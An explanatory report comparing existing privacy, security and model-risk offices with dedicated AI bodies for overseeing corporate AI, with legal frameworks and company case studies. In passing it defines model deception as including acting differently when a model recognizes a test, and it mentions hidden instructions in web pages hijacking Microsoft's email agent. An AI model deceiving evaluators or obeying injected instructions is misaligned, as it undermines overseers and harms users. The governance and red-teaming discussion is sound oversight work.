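# AI oversight inside organizations: existing privacy, security and risk offices or a dedicated AI body

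## The offices, the tasks and the choice between them

AI oversight inside an organization means deciding which AI systems it will build or use, on what conditions, and who can stop one that goes wrong. Suppose a retailer's customer service department wants an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as email, code or payment systems. This one would read a complaint, look up the order, decide whether a refund is due, and pay it, with no employee involved unless the sum is large. Someone has to approve this agent. The retailer already has a privacy officer, a security team, lawyers and a compliance department, and most of them have a standard way to review new systems, but nobody at the company works mainly on AI. Its managers can give the decision to one of these people, create a new post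 for it, or divide the work.

### The tasks

Whoever gets the job, the work is much the same. For the refund agent it comes to seven tasks:

1. Inventory: someone keeps a list of every AI system in the company, with an owner and a purpose for each, and adds the refund agent to it.
2. Intake: the customer service department describes what it wants, and a reviewer decides how much scrutiny the request needs. A tool that drafts emails might get through in a day. An agent that can pay out money should not.
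3. Impact assessment: a reviewer writes down what the agent is for, whom it could harm (customers it wrongly refuses, for a start) and which safeguards would help.
4. Testing: before any real customer meets the agent, testers feed it sample complaints, some of them fraudulent, and check what it pays.
5. Release decision: a named person says yes, no, or yes with conditions, such as a cap of $50 per refund, and answers for the result.
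6. Monitoring: once the agent is live, staff track its refunds, the complaints about it and any changes to the underlying model, since a vendor's update can alter how the agent behaves.
7. Incident response: if the agent starts refunding orders that nobody placed, somebody needs the authority and the technical means to switch it off. They then have to find the cause and put things right with the people affected.

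A company does not have to give all seven tasks to the same people. For example, the privacy office might write the impact assessment while the head of customer service decides whether to release the system. That manager would then be approving their own project.

The official frameworks divide the work differently but cover similar tasks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the main ones and reduces AI governance to keeping an inventory, classifying risks, applying proportionate controls, and monitoring. The US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard against which companies can be certified, calls for a risk assessment, plus an impact assessment where a system could seriously affect people or society. Some organizations lack even a single inventory, according to Dhiman,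 because their security, risk and legal teams each follow a different framework and end up with separate lists of AI systems and separate risk registers.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), gives US federal agencies an unusually explicit list of tasks. According to the National Law Review, agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. For "high-impact" uses, they must also test before deployment, write impact assessments before and during use, arrange for human oversight, and offer a remedy or an appeal to people affected by an AI-enabled decision. They must pause or end any high-impact use that falls short unless they grant a waiver, which they must report publicly with a justification. A company could easily forget to include an appeal in its own list, but a customer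 whom the refund agent turns down would probably want one.

### The existing offices and their procedures

The existing offices are the privacy, security, IT, data governance, legal, compliance and model risk functions that an organization had before it needed AI oversight. Privacy staff look after personal data. Security staff protect systems against attack and failure, and IT staff run those systems and usually control what anyone can install. Data governance staff decide who may use which data and keep it accurate. Lawyers deal with contracts and liability, and compliance staff check that the organization follows industry rules. Model risk teams, found mostly in banks, check the quantitative models behind decisions such as lending. Three of these offices have a well-documented standard procedure, and the dispute over AI oversight is largely about how far those procedures can be applied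 to AI.

The privacy office's procedure is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment that EU data protection law requires before an organization processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets a minimum of four parts:

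- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data it is;
- the measures planned against those risks, including safeguards and security measures.

According to Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, the assessment must come before the processing starts, while the project is still being planned. Responsibility stays with the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. The data protection officer, its in-house privacy adviser, only advises and has no veto under the GDPR. The company can go ahead with the refund agent against the officer's advice, but it must first consult the regulator if a high risk remains after all the safeguards.

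The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has drafted a standard form, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). The organization filling it in lists the harms that could follow if the processing works as designed, and separately the harms from malfunctions, accidents and unlawful access. It scores each risk for likelihood and severity, adds safeguards, and scores again. A very severe harm can make a risk unacceptable even when it is unlikely. The organization then records the data protection officer's advice and how it acted on it, and ticks one of four outcomes: rejected, referred to the regulator, approved, or approved on conditions. The form is optional, as the EDPB explained when it announced the draft in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), and organizations can keep their preferred method of risk analysis.

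Security offices use a risk assessment. A standard American version is NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US government's standards institute, which wrote it for federal agencies and invites private organizations to use it too. In outline, the assessor:

- establishes which assets are at stake, such as a payment system or a customer database;
- identifies the threats to them, including deliberate attacks, human or machine errors, structural failures and environmental disruptions;
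- looks for the vulnerabilities (weaknesses) that those threats could exploit;
- estimates how likely that is and how much harm would follow, which together give the level of risk.

The organization then uses the results to choose controls, such as tighter access rights, and to decide whether to authorize the system to operate. The assessment covers harms from losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of the systems that hold it. NIST warns that risk assessments are often imprecise and depend on the skill of the people who carry them out. They also go out of date as systems and threats change, so NIST wants organizations to repeat them throughout a system's life.

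The third procedure is model risk management, a practice developed in banking for listing, independently validating and monitoring quantitative models. The current American text is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It is non-binding advice, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank starts by listing the models it is using or developing. Validators then examine each important model, normally before anyone relies on it. They check whether its design and assumptions make sense and compare its output with actual results, such as the loan defaults it predicted with those that followed. The bank then keeps monitoring the model, because a model that worked well in one market can fail in another.

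Independence is part of what the regulators call "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence from its developers to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Any AI reviewer would need much the same qualities. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, though, so a bank with a refund agent would have to work out for itself which controls apply.

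A DPIA starts from personal data, a security assessment from an information system, and model risk management from a numerical estimate. An AI system can involve all three. Many organizations respond by adding questions about AI to their existing privacy paperwork, according to *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), a survey-based study from the IAPP, the main professional association for privacy staff. The expanded paperwork is one common form of AI impact assessment, a written review of an AI system's purpose, possible harms and safeguards.

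### The three lines

Many large organizations use a scheme called the three lines to describe how these offices relate. It divides risk work among those who run an activity, those who advise and challenge them, and internal auditors who check both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) introduced it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and later dropped "of defense" from the name. The IIA (2026) published its latest version on 8 July.

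For the refund agent, the first line is the customer service department, which runs the agent day to day and owns the risk. The second line includes the privacy officer who questions how much of a customer's history the agent needs to see and the compliance staff who monitor its refusals. Internal audit is the third line. Its auditors would typically check later whether the reviews took place, whether they were any good, and whether customer service kept to the conditions. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, explains that internal auditors may advise but may not take over management's decisions, and that reporting to the board helps them raise problems without undue influence. Internal audit therefore can't approve AI systems if it is to stay a third line, because an auditor who approved the refund agent could hardly give the board an independent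 opinion of that approval later.

The boundary between the first two lines is much less clear. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, Norman Marks observes that information security staff design and operate controls, which is first-line work, and also advise and challenge other departments, which is second-line work. He thinks the IIA's new definition of the second line is so broad that a finance department would fit it too, and he doubts that the scheme changes any decision a board makes. He may be right about that, but the distinction still matters for AI, because a team that builds AI tools for the business and also approves them does both first-line and second-line work, whatever it is called.

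### Forms and powers of a dedicated AI body

A dedicated AI body is an office, officer or committee whose main job is to oversee AI. An AI office has its own staff, who carry out reviews. A chief AI officer is a single executive, with or without a team. A management committee consists of senior people from several departments, who meet to decide cases and otherwise do their normal jobs. A board committee consists of directors, who are too far from daily work to review a refund agent but can ask the executives who approved it to explain their decision.

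Organizations can combine these forms. OODA Loop's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that the 2025 OMB memorandum gave each federal agency 60 days to designate a chief AI officer. It also required each agency to set up or designate an AI governance board, chaired at the level of deputy secretary, usually an agency's second-ranking official. An organization can designate a chief AI officer without hiring one by giving the title to someone who already has another post, such as the chief information officer. This blurs the line between a dedicated body and an existing office.

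The name of a body gives little idea of what it can do. Its powers may include:

- advice, which the business is free to ignore;
- approval, meaning that no system goes live without the body's consent;
- a veto, meaning that the body can block a system that others would have let through, or shut down one already running;
- a budget, either its own money for staff and testing or control over what the organization spends on AI.

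Approval and veto powers have different effects when a body is overloaded. If the committee never gets round to reviewing the refund agent, the agent stays off when it needs the committee's approval but goes live when the committee has only a veto.

Federal chief AI officers have a mixed mandate. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes an April 2025 fact sheet in which the administration recast them as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The memorandum that creates this role also requires their agencies to halt high-impact AI that fails the minimum requirements. Companies can give one person an equally broad mandate. Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes AI as one of the few enterprise risks for which a single leader is still expected to be responsible for the governance process, the approval decision and the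 consequences. Schellman is an audit firm with a commercial interest in the subject, so its generalization needs some caution, but some organizations will choose this arrangement.

### Deployers and frontier developers

The retailer in the example is a deployer, an organization that uses an AI system in its work, whether or not it built the system. It most likely pays for access to a model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The retailer chooses the refund limit, the tools the agent can use, and how closely staff watch it. The frontier developer decides whether to train a more capable model, which dangerous abilities to test for, and whether to release the model. A mistake in those decisions reaches every customer that builds on the model.

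Companies that build AI and companies that buy it also have access to different facts. The Federal Reserve notes that a bank that buys a model may not receive its code, data or methodology, because the vendor treats them as proprietary. A retailer is in the same position with its AI agent. It can test how the agent handles a thousand sample complaints, but it cannot examine how the developer trained the underlying model. The developer can examine the training but knows little about the retailer's refund policy or the people who try to defraud it.

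EU law relies on a similar distinction. Dhiman explains that a company's duties under the AI Act depend on the system's intended purpose and on the company's role, for example as the provider that puts the system on the market or the deployer that uses it. The heaviest duties apply to listed high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Dhiman's list of these uses does not include refunds. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The duties attach to systems and roles, not to a particular internal department, so companies have considerable freedom to decide who does the work.

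The categories overlap, since a frontier developer that uses its own model to write code or answer customers is also a deployer. Still, evidence from a bank or a retailer does not necessarily apply to a company that trains frontier models, or vice versa.

### The three positions

Supporters of existing offices want privacy, security, compliance and similar functions to extend their current reviews to AI. Supporters of a dedicated AI body want people whose main job is AI to do the reviews and have real power over the outcome. Supporters of the divided model want a central AI team to set rules and handle hard cases while existing offices do most reviews.

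Sentinella and colleagues found no clear best practice for where to put the people responsible for AI oversight, although most organizations in their 2024 survey had given primary responsibility to an existing office. "There isn't a consistent model yet," the IAPP's Ashley Casovan told AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication.

The positions differ partly over detection and skill. It is unclear whether reviewers using forms designed for databases and credit models will notice what can go wrong with an agent that acts by itself, or with a model capable of deception. Deception here means behaviour that leads people to a false belief about what a model did or will do, including behaving differently when it recognizes a test. Privacy lawyers know how to run a review but may know little about AI, while many machine learning engineers know AI but may know little about running a review. An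 organization has to decide which gap is easier to close.

Finally, each camp believes its own arrangement would withstand pressure from the business longer. The head of customer service wants the refund agent live before the holiday season, and the savings are easier to count than the possible harms. Any reviewer can give way to such pressure. Over time, an entire oversight office can come to serve the business it is meant to check, which is known as capture.

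## The case for giving AI oversight to existing offices

The argument for using existing offices starts with the staff, procedures and authority they already have. Suppose a retailer hires several thousand seasonal workers a year, and its recruitment department wants to buy a tool that scores every application and gives recruiters a ranked list. If the retailer appointed a head of AI to review the tool, that person would start with no staff, no procedures and no control over anyone's budget. The privacy office could begin the review immediately.

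The law also gives the privacy office a role in the project. The tool profiles applicants and affects who gets a job, so EU data protection law almost certainly requires a data protection impact assessment before the retailer uses it. If the retailer has a data protection officer, it must ask for that officer's advice on the assessment. The law protects the officer from dismissal for doing the job. A head of AI has no comparable standing, because the AI Act does not require a company to appoint or consult one.

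Existing offices are better placed to find out that a department is using an AI tool. A recruitment department, for example, can't pay for a tool without a purchase order or connect it to applicants' files without help from IT, so somebody reviews it whether or not anyone calls it AI. These reviews can miss AI features that vendors add to software approved years ago. But a new AI office would have to set up its own review process, and until it did, it would hear mainly about the projects that managers chose to mention.

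Once existing offices know about a tool, they already have the means to act. EU data protection law requires a written contract with any vendor that handles personal data on the retailer's behalf, and the contract must allow the retailer to audit the vendor. If the vendor won't explain what it does with applicants' data, the lawyers can enforce the contract and procurement can refuse to renew it. A new AI office would have to rely on them to do either. Existing offices also keep records of their past decisions and the reasons for them. If the security team turned the same vendor down three years ago over weak access controls, it can check whether the vendor has fixed them.

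CMS, an international law firm, makes a similar case for privacy staff because they know how to run impact assessments, are used to working with legal, IT and business departments, and apply GDPR principles every day (transparency, fairness, accountability) that also matter for AI. Sentinella and colleagues call privacy, along with ethics and compliance, "likely the better choice for leading AI governance", although they base this on a survey of how confident respondents felt. One US bank supervisor opposes treating AI as a separate risk category.

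These advantages help an office get access to projects and enforce its decisions, but recognizing a bad model depends on reviewers knowing what to ask. Supporters of existing offices reply that the necessary questions are easy to add to existing reviews.

### From a DPIA to an AI impact assessment

Each of the DPIA's four compulsory parts has room for questions about AI. For the screening tool, the retailer's expanded form could look like this:

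| Part of the DPIA | Questions the retailer reuses | Questions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Whose data does the tool handle, for what purpose and for how long? | Which model does the vendor use, and what data did it train the model on? What do recruiters do with the scores? |
| Necessity and proportionality | What is the legal basis? Would less data do? | Do people with high scores turn out to be better at the job? |
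| Risks to people | What could happen to applicants if their data leaked or somebody misused it? | Does the tool reject some groups more often than others? |
| Measures | Who has access, when does the retailer delete the files, and what does the contract require of the vendor? | Who can overrule a score? What happens when the vendor updates the model? |

The vendor probably trained the model on other companies' past applications. If the model learned to predict whom recruiters hired, it will reproduce those recruiters' preferences, including any prejudice. A model that learned to predict who did the job well is more likely to be useful, although there is no performance data on the applicants nobody hired. An ordinary DPIA of the retailer's own data use might not cover what the model learned to predict, because the training data came from other companies' applicants. The retailer usually can't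 inspect that data, so it has to ask the vendor and decide how far to trust the answer.

An existing office can test a hiring tool for bias itself. Suppose it runs the tool on old applications from 700 white applicants and 300 ethnic minority applicants. The tool shortlists 140 of the white applicants (20%) and 42 of the ethnic minority applicants (14%). Dividing 14 by 20 gives a ratio of 0.7. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. A low ratio does not prove that the tool is unfair, since the groups may differ in relevant experience, but someone should find out why the rates differ before the tool screens real applicants.

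The retailer needs to know each applicant's ethnicity to test for bias, but the GDPR normally forbids organizations to process such "special categories" of data. Until this year, the AI Act's exception for bias testing covered only providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July, adds Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers such as the retailer. The retailer may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough. It must pseudonymize the data, restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias has been corrected, if not before. It must also explain in its GDPR processing records why it needed the data.

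These conditions favour the existing offices, because the privacy office typically keeps those records and already knows how to apply most of the safeguards. The conditions also seem to prevent the retailer from sending the ethnicity data to the vendor, so the retailer would need someone in-house who can run the test. The amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so the retailer's form will include the question only if the retailer adds it.

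A DPIA usually doesn't ask enough about human review. The GDPR restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so a privacy officer will check that a person is involved. But a recruiter with 2,000 applications and a ranked list will probably read the top 100 and formally reject the applicant in 1,500th place without opening the application. Each week, the retailer could give recruiters a random sample of low-ranked applications with the scores hidden, and count how often they disagree with the tool. If they never disagree, either the tool is very good or the recruiters aren't reading carefully.

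Model updates fit the existing procedure fairly well, because the GDPR already requires an organization to review a DPIA when the risk changes. But privacy staff tend to look for new data or a new purpose, and a new version of the model may involve neither. The retailer therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates in advance, and a rule that somebody reruns the bias test on the same 1,000 applications before the new version goes live.

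The recruitment department describes the tool, the security team approves access and storage, an employment lawyer checks the test results against discrimination law, and the data protection officer records advice. A more senior executive than the head of recruitment should then give the final approval. The head of recruitment is a poor choice because the project is theirs. The data protection officer should not give it either, because the GDPR bars these officers from tasks that conflict with their role, and they would later have to monitor their own decision.

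Even with this many signatures, nobody may be responsible for checking whether a high score predicts good work, because that question falls outside privacy, security and employment law. A bank could give it to its model risk team, but most retailers don't have one. An expanded DPIA can include the question, but the retailer still has to find someone competent to answer it.

### What EU law and the ISO standards allow

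The AI Act contains several provisions that let organizations reuse what they have. The best known is in Article 27, which requires some deployers of high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using it. The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the organization will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect;
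- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the organization will do if the risks materialize.

A decent DPIA will already describe the process, the people affected and some of the risks. It is less likely to cover human oversight or what happens when something goes wrong.

In the original 2024 text, which Springlex reproduces, the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the DPIA wherever the DPIA already meets one of these obligations. The 2026 amendment replaced that phrase and lets deployers cross-refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy parts of it into the new assessment. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists this among the amendments' "greater allowances". The change settles how reuse works in practice, but it also makes clear that the fundamental rights assessment is a separate document, which can borrow from a DPIA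 only where the two overlap. Deployers also send its results to a market surveillance authority, whereas a DPIA normally stays in-house. The amended Article 27 requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire with space for such cross-references, and the Commission has asked for comments on a draft (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

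The retailer does not have to do any of this. According to Mishcon's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers that use a screening tool. Article 26(9) is more useful to them because it requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's information when they carry out a DPIA, so the Act relies directly on the privacy office's procedure.

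Financial institutions get a broader concession. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI to run a quality management system with 13 elements, including design controls, testing and an accountability framework that assigns responsibilities. Under Article 17(4), a bank or insurer that builds its own high-risk system meets ten of the 13 by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes on it. According to the Act's recitals, this is meant to avoid overlaps, and financial institutions that deploy high-risk systems should get similar relief from their monitoring duty. The ten include the accountability framework, so a bank can leave responsibility for AI where its current rules put it. The bank must still follow the AI Act itself for the other three, which are risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. These three depend most on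 knowing how an AI system behaves. The concession is therefore good evidence that lawmakers accept existing structures, but weaker evidence that they consider existing reviews sufficient.

The 2026 amendments did not change Article 17(4), judging by the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, the Commission's consolidated text. They also did not change Article 17(3), which lets other regulated providers, such as makers of medical devices, build the same elements into the quality systems they already run. The amending law's recitals describe these provisions as ways to reduce the compliance burden, and the Commission must publish guidance on them for AI in regulated products by August 2027.

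The postponement to December 2027 became law on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment tools among the systems the postponement covers. According to Orrick, a system already on the market before December 2027 must meet the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies it later. That gives the retailer a second reason to keep track of the vendor's updates. The amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies must support "AI literacy" among the people who operate AI for them, but need not guarantee any particular level. An existing office can therefore take on AI work without proving that it understands AI, which makes using one easier but somewhat less reassuring.

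The European Commission and the EU's privacy regulators are still writing joint guidelines on how to apply the AI Act and the GDPR together. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* list the relation between data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) and fundamental rights assessments among the topics. The IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in June that the final guidelines could come by the end of 2026.

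The technical argument for using existing offices comes from ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. Dhiman explains that it has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and ISO 9001, for quality. In all three, the main requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organization's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation and improvement. All three also follow the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which an organization sets objectives, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. The privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27701, builds on the same structure. A company with a security certificate already has internal audits, management reviews and a procedure for correcting failures, and can add AI to each. Some security teams treat ISO/IEC 42001 as simply an extension of their existing certificate.

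But the shared clauses mostly cover how to run a management system, and an organization can run one well without knowing much about AI. The AI content is largely in an annex of 38 controls and in an impact assessment, which a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, describes in more detail. That part is new work for any office. A certificate also doesn't establish that a company complies with the AI Act. European standards bodies are writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, for Article 17 of the Act, and CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the October 2025 draft.

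### IBM, TELUS and Randstad

Three large companies have followed this route and described the results in case studies for Sentinella and colleagues. IBM gave responsibility for AI to its Chief Privacy Office, which eventually became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The office already had a program for tracking privacy assessments and managing GDPR compliance, which it extended to AI. Technical specialists adapted the software, lawyers worked out what the new assessments had to cover, and compliance specialists in the business units help manage assessments and controls for new AI systems. IBM says the privacy tools made the transition smooth and kept it from slowing AI development. The privacy office shares oversight with an AI Ethics Board, which governs policy and practice.

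TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, relies on its Data & Trust Office to oversee AI. When generative AI became widely available, the office wrote policies and training based on its existing principles. It then worked with the technology team on a platform where employees can use outside vendors' models under TELUS's control. Data stewards in each part of the business help their colleagues submit AI impact assessments. The most unusual feature is the Purple Team, which any employee can join. Before TELUS releases an AI tool to all its employees or customers, the team attacks it to find weaknesses, as a "red team" would, and works on fixes, as a "blue team" would. Its members can include customer service agents, who might well think of awkward questions that a privacy lawyer would miss.

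Randstad is the closest to the retailer's example because its business is recruitment. In 2018, its legal and data protection department noticed that more advanced analytics could cause legal problems and brought in the IT department. The two departments wrote AI principles together in 2019. Randstad still has no independent AI function. A working group of employees with AI roles handles daily business, a steering committee makes the main decisions and reviews cross-border uses, and a separate advisory board considers ethical questions.

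These are the companies' own accounts, and they contain almost no results. IBM does not report how many AI systems its office has rejected or changed, or how long a review takes. TELUS says it won't release tools until they are "proven safe", but it doesn't define that standard or say how many flaws its Purple Team has found. It reports that its customer support tool was the first generative AI to receive an ISO privacy-by-design certification. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show whether the tool's answers are correct. Randstad publishes no figures on how its tools treat different groups of applicants, the information a job seeker would most want.

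It is also unclear how deliberately companies choose this arrangement. Sentinella and colleagues observe that privacy and legal departments often ended up responsible for AI after doing much of the early work, and that at Randstad responsibility went to the first department to raise the issue. The three cases show that large companies can run AI oversight from an existing office, but not whether this works better than the alternatives, since none of the companies tried another arrangement.

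### The objection about personal data

The main objection is that an office that reuses its forms will keep looking for the same kinds of risk, which for a privacy office means risks to personal data. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, notes that the GDPR protects people's rights over their data, while the AI Act is a product safety law with a concern for individual rights built in. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 fundamental rights that the AI Act identifies, of which data protection is only one, and argue that AI can affect others too.

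The problem is worst at intake. Suppose the retailer also buys a tool that writes job advertisements. The tool handles no personal data, so the privacy office has no reason to open a DPIA, and nobody asks the added questions about bias. Yet if the tool keeps describing the ideal candidate as "young and energetic", it will put off older applicants before the screening tool processes any applications.

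The complaint about forms has a convincing answer, because organizations can change them. The retailer can replace "Does this system use personal data?" with "Does this system use AI?" and send every yes to a reviewer. The DPIA is also broader than its critics sometimes suggest, because it covers risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, including discrimination. IBM and TELUS have both extended their procedures beyond data protection.

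Changing a reviewer's habits is harder. Privacy staff learn to collect as little data as possible, and CMS warns that this creates a conflict when more data would make an AI system more trustworthy. In the bias test, for example, a conscientious privacy officer's first instinct would be to refuse to collect applicants' ethnicity, even though Article 4a makes the collection lawful. CMS also points out that privacy staff are already busy and may not know enough about algorithms, but it still thinks they can play a valuable part if they get training and clearly defined roles.

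IBM responded by bringing in technical specialists and renaming the office. An office with new questions, a new intake rule and new staff can probably review the screening tool competently. By then it also has much of what a dedicated AI body would have, but its staff still have all their privacy work to do.

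## The case for a dedicated AI body

Supporters of a dedicated AI body think existing offices have two problems that better forms can't fix: no single office is responsible for an AI system as a whole, and the people who review it have other jobs.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent misreads complaints written in poor English and wrongly refuses many of the customers who send them. Before launch, the privacy officer confirmed that the agent sees only the data it needs, the security team restricted its access to the payment system, and the lawyers approved the refund policy it follows. They all did their jobs properly. The finance department notices that refunds are down and welcomes the drop. Somebody should have tested whether the agent understands the customers who write to it, but no office was responsible for doing so.

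SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich (2026), in *The Case for Treating AI Governance as a Standalone Imperative*, trace this gap to what each office examines. Privacy staff typically oversee data flows, and security staff oversee software applications. They argue that AI oversight has to examine the use case, which includes the business purpose and setting as well as the model, its training and its data. A model that is fairly harmless when drafting product descriptions can do harm when deciding who gets a refund. They name bias, unexplainable decisions and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) as risks outside the usual work of privacy and security teams.

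An existing office can add questions about all of these, as the retailer did with its DPIA. But if five offices can each add a question about hallucinations, quite possibly none will, or each will assume another has checked the answer. SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich therefore want a central team of AI risk specialists, led by a "quarterback" who reviews every use case and can enforce safeguards.

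They think only organizations that rely heavily on AI need this team. In their model, existing offices first add AI to their duties. As use spreads, the offices form working groups and standardize their reviews, although the members still do this part-time. The third stage is a permanent team or, in a smaller organization, one person. This makes their position more moderate than the word "imperative" suggests, and partly compatible with the case for existing offices.

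The article offers no data, however, and doesn't specify how much AI use is too much for part-time reviewers. SchianodiCola also advises Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the article recommends the kind of automated workflows and continuous monitoring that such companies provide. Sethaphanich is a lawyer at McDonald's, which doesn't sell such products.

### When part-time oversight stops working

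A threshold is plausible because one officer can review only so many projects. If the retailer's privacy officer can spare one day a week for AI and a proper review takes two days, the officer can complete about 26 reviews a year. That is plenty for a company that buys ten AI tools, but a company with 200 projects would need 400 days of review, or nearly two full-time jobs, not counting checks on systems already running. Large companies reach this scale. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, the company's internal IT division alone has had more than 80 AI projects under way at once.

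Fontys ICT, a Dutch university of applied sciences, faced the same problem on a much smaller scale. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes its six-month pilot of an AI platform with 300 users. Students and staff logged in to a single chat page and chose among models from several companies. A software gateway controlled who could use which model, sent requests to servers in the EU by default, and limited spending.

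The technology worked well. The pilot had no privacy incidents, and the chat page never reached its $500 monthly cap. But the engineers had to decide which rules the gateway would enforce. They added Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the day after its release, judged case by case who could send data to American servers, and usually answered requests for direct access to models within two working days. They had no written criteria for choosing models and no approval chain, and they weighed the same considerations differently from one another. Nobody was responsible for checking whether providers had changed their terms. Huijts and Suilen concede that this was good enough only because no provider changed its terms during the pilot.

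Their solution is an AI Officer who reports to the institution's leadership. The officer would:

- approve and retire models, and keep a record of the reasons;
- decide who gets access to the more expensive or risky ones;
- schedule reviews of providers' terms with the privacy and legal teams;
- advise teachers and researchers on appropriate use;
- plan the budget.

Huijts and Suilen argue that this role "is not an extension of existing IT or privacy functions". Engineers can connect a model but have no authority to decide whether the money should go to a few research projects or to basic access for every student. Privacy officers and administrators can't judge whether a provider's technical claims are true, though they know how to make institutional decisions. A small team could share the role as long as it had the power to approve or reject models.

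The Fontys pilot is good evidence that someone must make these decisions, but weaker evidence that this requires a new role. Fontys did not test an AI Officer. Its engineers lacked criteria, records and a schedule, which a privacy office with some technical help could probably supply.

An existing procedure, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), prompted the project. SURF, a Dutch research and education network, recommended in December 2024 that institutions not adopt Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its DPIA had found opaque data collection, fabricated personal data and incomplete answers to people who asked for their own data, among other problems. SURF reduced the risk rating to medium in September 2025. Fontys learned from the DPIA which tool to distrust, but it still had to decide which tools to offer instead, to whom and at what cost. Those decisions have as much to do with teaching and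 money as with privacy, which is the best argument for giving them to an AI Officer.

### From intake to decision at Microsoft

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is a much larger example. It writes the company's internal rules, helps staff and customers apply them, reviews difficult cases and works on public policy.

A review begins while a product is still being designed. The engineers register the system in a company-wide tool and answer a few factual questions, which the tool uses to assign requirements. A "responsible AI champion" from their part of the company reviews their impact assessment. Before release, the engineers submit a more detailed account of the data, possible harms and safeguards. If the product uses generative AI or has a sensitive use, experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other teams examine this account.

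The office's Sensitive Uses team reviews the cases with the most serious possible consequences. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a team with backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, data science, social science and law, among other fields. The team can consult a wider panel, and its reviews result in requirements that often go beyond the company's general standard.

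The review of Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's chatbot, shows what a dedicated AI body can add. The reviewers considered whether the system might imitate a real person's voice, and the product team then built a check that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices a user can select. An ordinary privacy or security review could have raised the same question, but a review form designed for databases would not obviously include it.

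The team also reviewed Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars. The team and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in a web page or document that could take control of the agent. The developers tested for these risks and made the agent ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. That exception seems to depend heavily on how the user words the request. Microsoft released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

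According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company carried out more than 450 sensitive-use reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, roughly a quarter of the 1,900 or so since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Over the same period, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. That is about ten every working day, so most can't have received nearly as much attention as Copilot Voice. Microsoft relies on the initial questions to identify the risky ones.

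The office's power to block a project depends on the type of case. Microsoft keeps a list of restricted uses, and employees can't deploy an outside vendor's AI for a prohibited purpose. For a sensitive use, the office can impose conditions or advise a team not to proceed. The company's senior leaders, who also run the business, make the final decision in novel, high-impact cases.

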